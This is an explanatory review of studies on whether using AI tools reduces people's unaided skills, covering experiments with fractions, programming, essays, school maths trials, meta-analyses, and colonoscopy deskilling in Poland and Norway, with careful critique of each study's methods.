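In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants also chose whether to use AI. Those who used it later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but the two groups may have differed in skill from the start.

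### Less ability, less effort or less practice?

Even if the 6-point gap is real, it doesn't show that anyone became worse at fractions. Participants knew their pay didn't depend on their scores, so they had little reason to struggle through the last three problems. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each of the three experiments the extra skipping is about half as large as the gap in problems solved. So up to about half of the gap could come from people who didn't try.

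Liu and colleagues treat the skipping as a finding in itself, because they think persistence matters for learning. They suggest that people had come to expect instant answers, but they did not test this explanation. People also skip problems they can't do, so skipping doesn't measure persistence alone.

The controls may also have done better because they had more practice. They had just done 11 or 12 problems by themselves, with corrections, while many AI users had done hardly any. Adults who learned fractions at school and haven't used them for years may need a few problems to remember how to divide one by another. If so, the AI group might have done no worse than people who had spent those ten minutes reading the news. None of the experiments included a group like that, so they can't distinguish harm caused by AI from the benefit of practice.

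The distinction may not matter much for a student, because a person who misses practice every day doesn't acquire the skill, but it does matter for claims about deskilling. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people learning something new. According to Anthropic, which ran the study and sells AI coding tools, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. They all used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

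The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution at any time, and the other had none. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Most of the questions were about finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills a programmer needs to check code written by AI.

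The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. Anthropic describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the score about a quarter lower. Because so few people took part, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 30 points.

The AI users took about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, but this difference was not significant. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which may have taught them debugging.

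Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use:

| What the person did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
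| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 86% comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence about that way of working. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the engineers without AI. Like Liu and colleagues' hint-seekers, these people chose how to use the AI, and better or more curious programmers may ask better questions.

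This is evidence that people failed to learn a skill, since nobody knew Trio beforehand. The quiz came straight after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may not predict what people know later.

Many programmers now use agents, which edit code directly instead of answering questions in a sidebar. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent, and others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate games in less time. But they did much worse (by more than 0.8 standard deviations) on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained.

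Balepur and colleagues then asked everyone to add features to their own game with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, probably because they started from better code. Adjusting for the quality of the first version reverses the result, but the agent had improved that version, so the adjusted comparison loses much of the protection of random assignment. The agent users understood their code less, but there is no clear evidence that this made them worse at the next task. The study also had no group without AI.

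### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is more famous than any of these studies and harder to interpret. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov et al., 2026), 54 adults each wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Each used either ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG. The ChatGPT users were worse at quoting from the essay they had just written and had weaker connectivity between brain regions.

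Connectivity here means how closely the signals from different brain regions vary together. It measures brain activity during a task, not physical wiring, so weaker connectivity isn't a sign of damage. Weaker connectivity is to be expected when ChatGPT does part of the writing, and so is poor quoting, because it is hard for people to quote sentences they didn't write.

The claim that an effect carries over depends on a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written alone had access to it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, and they were volunteers. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper about AI in scholarship, people who had started without AI had better recall.

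The swap makes this comparison hard to interpret because the two groups differed both in what they had done for four months and in what they were doing that day. The former ChatGPT users were writing an essay alone for the first time in the study, while the others had already done so three times. To tell whether using ChatGPT had harmed the former users or they only lacked practice, the researchers would need to compare them with people writing their first essay without AI.

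The study's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", but later researchers have been more cautious. *When disclosure rules are not enough* objects that the study did not directly measure how participants took in information or which learning strategies they used, and concludes that this evidence doesn't justify a general claim that generative AI impairs cognition. Jolakoski and colleagues built a mathematical model of how AI might cause long-term cognitive decline. Strong evidence of such a decline would have helped their case, but they write that the study doesn't establish permanent change in the brain, and that irreversible decline caused by AI remains a hypothesis.

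### Does it matter how the AI helps?

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also used fraction problems, partly because Liu and colleagues had. Its chatbot explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if explicitly asked. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised on ten problems and then did six new ones without AI.

In Maier and colleagues' study, people who had practised with the chatbot solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot was harmless, because its users could have done between about 11 points worse and 5 points better. That range includes the 6-point loss in Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2. Maier and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, so it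 would miss an effect of 0.20, the size in Experiment 2, about half the time.

Maier and colleagues think their chatbot may have done less harm because people had to ask for answers. Only 39% of its users ever requested a full answer, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI users said they mainly asked for answers. This is plausible, but the two studies differed in other ways. Maier and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would take the test without AI, which gave them a good reason to practise. They also used a different AI model and recruited in a different country.

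The experiment mainly tested two ways of discouraging people from asking for answers, and for this comparison the researchers did assign people at random. Some participants received metacognitive feedback, a short message after each problem that described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The messages never told anyone to ask for less help. Other participants were in a points scheme, in which a correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance and 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth money. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

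Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer. Chatbot users who got feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for those who didn't. The evidence for both effects is weak. Maier and colleagues had committed in advance to one-sided tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction, but both results would narrowly miss significance on the more common two-sided test. The people who got feedback also did only about as well as those who had practised without AI, so at best the feedback removed a disadvantage of using the chatbot.

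The points scheme made people use the chatbot less, but they did no better afterwards. Those who had the points scheme without feedback solved 58% of the test problems, the lowest score of any group, though the difference may be due to chance. Using AI less doesn't seem to be enough to improve unaided performance, perhaps because the scheme also discouraged some people from asking for useful explanations.

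The timing of help may also matter. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes an experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026) on creative problem-solving. People who used ChatGPT freely were more creative while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they worked alone. The people who did best on the later task had followed a procedure in which they came up with their own ideas first and then used ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them.

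### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

Several experiments found that AI helped people while they had it but made no clear difference afterwards. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people with AI finished a game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people without it. They had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI. People who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31).

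*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a similar result from Karny and colleagues (2024), who detected neither skill loss nor learning after the AI was removed. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Aysa Fan describes an experiment with 117 people by Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025), in which ChatGPT improved the essays people wrote but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Maier and colleagues cite their own meta-analysis of programming studies, in which generative AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on learning. Shen and Tamkin's 17-point gap may therefore be larger than is typical for programming.

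In a supervised experiment with 211 people, which Aysa Fan also describes, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, a much longer delay than in Liu and colleagues' experiments or Shen and Tamkin's. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Both groups had chosen how to use the assistant.

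The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes asked people to learn about an unfamiliar topic, which a chatbot can teach by explaining it well. Liu and colleagues' participants mostly knew how to add fractions already, so having an AI do the sums taught them little and deprived them of practice. But Shen and Tamkin's engineers were also learning something new, and they did worse with AI. They had 35 minutes to produce working code, and with the assistant they could do it without understanding Trio.

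## Do students who use AI learn less over weeks and months?

Students with a chatbot usually hand in better homework, but most of this advantage disappears in exams without AI. In some studies they do worse on those exams than students who never had a chatbot, and in several other trials they do better. Most of this research covers days or weeks, and little of it follows the same students for longer than a term.

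### A Turkish high school

The best-known school trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which a journal published in 2025. According to their preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions over the semester. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

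The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Control classes had their books and notes. Classes with "GPT Base" also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running GPT-4. Classes with "GPT Tutor" had the same model with extra instructions. Teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was supposed to offer hints without revealing the answer.

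| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base users scored 5.4 percentage points lower on the exam than the controls. Most accounts of the trial give this as "17%", which is the drop relative to the controls' score. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, and the true loss could be from about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores, so its safeguards prevented a loss. GPT Base users didn't think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users mistakenly thought they had done better on the exam.

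Besides giving hints, GPT Tutor had the right solutions, which GPT Base lacked. When the researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. To see whether these errors caused the loss on the exam, Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Logical errors lowered practice scores a lot but made no clear difference to the exam loss. They concluded that pupils did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch.

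GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones seldom get high-school maths wrong. They would mislead pupils less often but also make copying more rewarding, so the loss in learning could be smaller or larger with a current chatbot.

The trial is also weaker evidence about learning over months than its length suggests. Each exam covered that day's topic and came straight after the practice. The trial was therefore more like four short experiments, similar to those that tested adults minutes after they lost access to the AI, than a test of what pupils remembered at the end of term. Its main advantage over those experiments is that it used real lessons and real grades.

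### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested students after a much longer delay. He gave 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI, and randomly assigned them to work either with ChatGPT or without any AI. About 45 days later, he invited them to a session without telling them its purpose and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

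The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the test right and the other group 68.5%, a large gap (0.68 standard deviations), although the true figure could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.12. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Almost the same number were missing from each group, which is reassuring, but the kinds of student who missed the test may have differed between the groups.

ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for the others, so they may have remembered less only because they studied less. Barcaui adjusted for study time and still found a gap of 6.5 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 11. But the standard errors he gives for the two adjusted averages imply a wider interval, from about 0 to 13, so it is unclear whether these students learned less per hour of study with ChatGPT than without it.

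The test also doesn't match the task well. Each student prepared one topic, but the questions covered all the topics evenly, so each student faced many questions on topics they had heard about only in other people's presentations, if at all. It isn't clear why using ChatGPT to prepare a talk on one topic would make someone worse at questions on another.

Barcaui did not test students' knowledge before the study or straight after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group might have forgotten more or learned less in the first place. The paper includes forgetting curves that fall faster for the ChatGPT group, but both curves start from an assumed 100%. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided AI, and if some of those students used it, the true gap may be larger.

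### Maths students before and after ChatGPT

A trial with 85 students can't show whether students in general are learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, employs four of the five researchers.

The study did not randomly assign students and had no data on who used AI, so it compared word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, with graph problems, which are not. If students were using AI to get through their homework, they should have become faster at word problems only.

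Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change among fifth graders, who presumably have less freedom to use chatbots. In college placement tests, time on word problems fell by 12% when students were unsupervised but did not fall when they were supervised.

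Students who spend less time on homework don't necessarily learn less. To measure learning, the researchers looked at students who practised on ALEKS and then retook the placement test under supervision. ALEKS normally picks questions to suit the student, which would distort a comparison over time, so they used only the one question in 30 that it assigns regardless of the student's earlier answers. This left 6,698 answers to 66 questions, from mid-2020 to the end of 2025.

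The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If students used to get 80% of word problems right, their odds were 4 to 1, and a 25% fall makes them 3 to 1, or 75% right. Given the study's margin of error, the new figure could be between 69% and just under 80%. FutureEd's newspaper-style account, *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, describes a fall from about 80% to about 60%, but a drop that large would cut the odds by more than 60%, not 25%.

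On unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could plausibly explain why results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. This claim is too strong, because the two changes could have different causes. Students using AI during the unsupervised tests would alone explain the rise. The fall could come from something else that affects word problems more than graphs, such as weaker reading after the pandemic.

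Supervised scores on the two kinds of problem showed no clear sign of diverging before ChatGPT, which is some evidence against this alternative, though the data include only about two years from that period. A more basic limitation is that the homework times and the test scores come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their homework later got the answers wrong. Each quarter brings new students, so the study has no drop-out in the usual sense, but the kind of student who retakes the test may have changed.

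### Trials in which AI helped

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, undergraduates with access to AI did better on unaided tests. The experiment is a useful contrast to Barcaui's because all students had the same 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In the latest version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the AI group led by 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) immediately afterwards, when the control group averaged 56%, and by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) a week later. All but six of the 211 students returned for the second session.

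Neither the gain after a week (p = 0.068) nor the AI group's advantage on a second essay written without AI (p = 0.083) quite reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. Cheating explains some of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so cheating can't explain the gain a week later.

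Contractor and Reyes distinguish how long students study from how much they learn in that time, which could reconcile their results with Barcaui's. Their students with AI spent less of their 35 minutes writing and more of it reading and searching, and they learned more. Barcaui's students could stop whenever they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped much earlier. AI might make an hour of study more useful while leading students to study for fewer hours. Homework is more like Barcaui's setting, since students decide when they are finished.

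According to Contractor and Reyes, Google's LearnLM Team (2026) ran a longer trial in Sierra Leone. The team randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms either to continue as usual or to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Afterwards, pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI. The analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 enrolled pupils. Google has an interest in the result, and the comparison was with ordinary teaching, so some of the gain may come from reorganising the lessons around a new activity. Even so, this is the best evidence here that an AI tool can improve unaided performance over a period of weeks.

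Smaller trials have found gains with ordinary chatbots too. Contractor and Reyes cite one by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which 187 dental students trained for a week with instructional videos. Those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided test of operating skills in virtual reality. In another, by Kavadella and colleagues (2024), 77 dental students did an assignment using either ChatGPT or an ordinary literature search. The ChatGPT group later scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on an unannounced exam.

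Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Students who had an AI code generator did far better than the others during training (by 1.67 standard deviations). They did about the same on a test right afterwards, and perhaps somewhat better a week later. The AI had done a lot of their work, but there was no sign that they had learned less.

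Larger trials tend to find smaller effects. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils. They all used the same maths software, with or without AI help, and some also had to follow a mastery rule, which required them to show that they could do one kind of problem before moving on. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. A week later, the only encouraging result came from pupils who had both AI and the mastery rule. It was marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised. Because the study was so large, a marginally significant result suggests that the effect is small.

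In a university course on mathematical proofs, 153 students were randomly assigned early or late access to an AI support system. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that those with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and those with late access averaged 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

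### What remains of the pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. That estimate can make AI look good for learning if some of the studies let students use AI in the final test, because those studies measure how well students perform with AI rather than how much they learned.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of learning in programming courses, with 1,069 participants in total. In three of the ten, students in the AI group could still use AI during the exam.

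| Studies included | Effect of AI on exam scores (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | +0.14 | −0.18 to +0.47 |
| Three with AI in the exam | +0.76 | +0.24 to +1.28 |
| Seven without AI in the exam | −0.06 | −0.36 to +0.24 |

Without the three studies, the average gain disappears. But the remaining seven don't rule out an effect, because their interval includes a loss as big as the one in Turkey and a gain almost as big as the one in Sierra Leone. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and the other six compared groups that might have differed from the start.

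Seven of the ten programming studies lasted less than ten weeks. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies, but with only three longer ones, even a considerable difference would be hard to detect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, also found no significant difference by study length.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a more positive result, an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.29). Maier and colleagues' estimate is compatible with this, since its interval includes 0.19. But many experiments in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average doesn't show how using ChatGPT for homework affects learning. The comparison groups also vary, so the same tool could seem helpful in one trial and useless in another. Some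 trials compare AI with ordinary study, while others compare it with a demanding alternative, such as the active learning classes in a college physics trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025).

The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that compares education systems, concluded in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that general-purpose chatbots improve the work students produce without necessarily improving learning, and that the advantage disappears or reverses in exams without AI. By contrast, it said that tools designed for education "tend to show sustained improvements in learning".

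The trials don't fit this division neatly. GPT Tutor was designed for education but produced no gain on the exam, whereas Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with ordinary ChatGPT. "Sustained" also overstates the evidence, because so few trials test students more than a week or two after they lose access to the tool. OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) adds that losing the "productive struggle" of learning can reduce attention and perseverance. This concern is reasonable, but researchers can't confirm it from exam scores.

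### Which features separate gain from loss?

How students use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. Most of the evidence for this is weak because students chose how to use the AI, as they did in Liu and colleagues' comparison of hints and answers. Some of the groups are also tiny. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who had AI write for them and later lost their gains were 9% of the AI users, or about seven people.

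Six experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes provide better evidence. Each gave learners the same AI tool and randomly steered some of them towards using it differently. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six. One of these was the Turkish trial, and the other three used a structured sequence of prompts, written advice and a requirement to take notes. In one of the remaining two experiments, a tutor that guided students step by step taught them no more than ChatGPT did. In the other, written advice led students to paste in questions less often but didn't raise their exam scores.

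| Feature | Randomised or observed? | Result on unaided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of answers | Randomised, but combined with correct solutions | 0.18 standard deviations better than a plain chatbot |
| Taking notes while using AI | Randomised | 0.13 to 0.14 better |
| Structured sequence of prompts | Randomised | 0.78 better |
| Written advice on using AI | Randomised, in two experiments | 0.22 better in one, no gain in the other |
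| Attempting the problem first | Observed | Unclear |
| Teacher involvement | Randomised only as part of a package | 0.26 better than ordinary lessons |
| Time spent on homework | Observed | Losses mainly among the fastest finishers |
| Prior attainment | Observed | No clear pattern |

Students given hints, notes, prompts or advice did better than students who used the same AI without them, but these results don't show that they did better than they would have without AI. In Turkey, pupils given hints did only as well as the control group.

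There is a good argument for making students attempt a problem before they get help, because they have to work out what they don't understand. This fits Oreopoulos and colleagues' finding that AI was most clearly useful after a mistake. But they randomised access to AI and the mastery rule, and did not compare help before an attempt with help after one.

The role of teachers is equally hard to isolate. In Sierra Leone, teachers brought Gemini into their lessons, and in Turkey they wrote the solutions and warnings that GPT Tutor used. Neither trial had a group that used the same tool without the teachers' contribution, so a school that bought the software and left pupils alone with it might not get the same results.

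The finding about homework time comes from a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes describe. AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while AI users who spent as long on it as students without AI scored the same as those students. The fast finishers may already have been less interested in the subject, which could also explain their lower scores. Still, the pattern fits the short study times in Brazil and the falling times on ALEKS. A school could test whether spending less time causes the loss by requiring all students to spend the same time on their homework.

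In the Turkish trial, both AI tools narrowed the gaps between pupils during practice, with the weakest gaining most, but the gaps on the exam were as wide as in classes without AI.

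## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already had?

Most people in the studies so far were learning something new or practising something half-remembered, so those studies provide little evidence about deskilling. The best evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, and it is mixed. Doctors in Poland found growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without AI after their centres introduced it, but a Norwegian study with more colonoscopies detected no lasting change. Very few studies have measured deskilling in other professions.

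### What the doctors are looking for

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the colon, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The main targets are adenomas, a kind of polyp (a growth on the lining) that can turn into cancer. That change usually takes 5 to 10 years, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who finds an adenoma in time can remove it, but doctors miss roughly 22% to 26% of them, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026).

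Computer-aided detection is AI that analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the doctor looks there.

The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Zhang and colleagues report that each extra percentage point goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the colonoscopy. If that holds in reverse, a fall of 6 points would change the risk by a factor of

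1 ÷ 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20

or about 20% more cancers. Since about one patient in 1,000 develops such a cancer each year, this would mean roughly one extra case a year for every 5,000 patients.

This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a correlation. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East suggest that doctors with high detection rates prevent more cancers because they inspect the whole colon carefully. If so, finding or missing a few more tiny adenomas might matter much less than the formula implies.

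### The fall in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced computer-aided detection in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The AI-assisted rate in the last row comes from GI & Hepatology News.

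| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres.

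The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). This is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

### What else could explain it?

Nobody randomised when the doctors got AI, so the fall could have other causes.

The patients seen before and after AI differed, but the known differences do little to explain the fall in the detection rate. Women made up 62% of patients before AI and 55% afterwards. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the rate. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 0.73, and adjusting for the measured differences makes the fall slightly larger. Unmeasured differences, such as smoking, could still have affected the rate.

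The way patients were chosen for AI could also explain part of the fall in detection, but not all of it. The centres were supposed to decide at random, by examination date, who got AI, but Zhou says it is unclear whether this happened for every patient. If staff saved the AI for patients who seemed likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. But this would not change the detection rate for both groups combined. Across all 1,382 colonoscopies done after AI arrived, with and without it, that rate was 24.0%, still 4.5 percentage points lower than before.

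Workload could explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in the same length of time. Tired or hurried doctors may inspect the colon less carefully. The Polish study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to test this. In a study that Zhang and colleagues describe, each extra minute of effective inspection was associated with 49% higher odds of finding an adenoma. By that estimate, inspecting for about one minute less would be enough to produce the whole fall in detection.

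A seasonal effect is harder to rule out. The study ran from September to March, so it mostly compared autumn with winter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) lists seasonal changes among the possible causes. Data from similar centres that had not yet adopted AI would have shown whether detection fell there too.

Chance is a weaker explanation. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, told GI & Hepatology News that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. This is a good reason not to judge individual doctors, because each did only about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI and 34 after. But across all 19 doctors, a fall this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.009). Budzyń and his colleague Romańczyk were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher rates. Chance may explain this,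 because a centre that happens to have a good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

### A lost skill or a new habit?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors changed their habits instead. For example, a doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp might scan the screen less actively when there are no boxes. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less far when they watched colonoscopy videos with computer-aided detection. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the change persists once the AI is off.

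*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) interprets the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining. This is possible, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else. Exposing more of the lining might also be expected to help doctors find more adenomas when they had AI, but they found adenomas in fewer colonoscopies than before AI was introduced.

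In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. They also point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. In Poland, AI-assisted colonoscopies had a detection rate 2.9 points higher than unaided ones from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than unaided ones from before AI was introduced. Both differences could be due to chance, but they show how a trial could make AI look helpful when overall detection has fallen.

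### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the inexperienced ones between 100 and 1,000. All 13 together did 5,013 during the study. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

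Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors did about equally well in all three phases. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), not adjusted for differences between patients. Patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy changed a little, and a rough reweighting suggests that this change accounts for about half of the 1.1-point fall.

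The inexperienced doctors' average detection rate kept over half of its gain from AI in the last phase, but mostly because the mix of doctors changed. Three of the seven, who had all started with below-average detection rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase, which raised the group's average. Once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the odds ratio is 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), or practically no change.

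Even this may be too favourable, because patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make doctors more likely to find polyps. The inexperienced doctors were also, on average, 17 months further into the study, so one might expect them to have improved. They may have learned less than they would have without AI, but the study had no group without AI to compare them with. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results among endoscopists trained with AI than among those trained without it, but it included only six people.

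Pedersen and colleagues also classify three of the experienced doctors as "deskilled" and three as "upskilled", but these labels mean only that a doctor's detection rate went down or up. One "deskilled" doctor found polyps in 11 of 95 colonoscopies before AI and 11 of 117 after it, which is weak evidence of a lost skill.

### Do the two studies disagree?

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
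|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked unaided | While still using AI for other patients | After AI was removed |
| Odds ratio, after vs before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Norwegian interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, which is evidence against a lasting loss that large. But the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a smaller loss. For doctors who start at 28.3%, this would be a fall of about 2 to 5 percentage points.

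Comparing the estimates directly gives a similar answer. Their ratio is 0.69 ÷ 0.93 = 0.74, with an interval of about 0.54 to 1.03. The interval only just includes 1 (p ≈ 0.07), so the difference between the studies could be due to chance.

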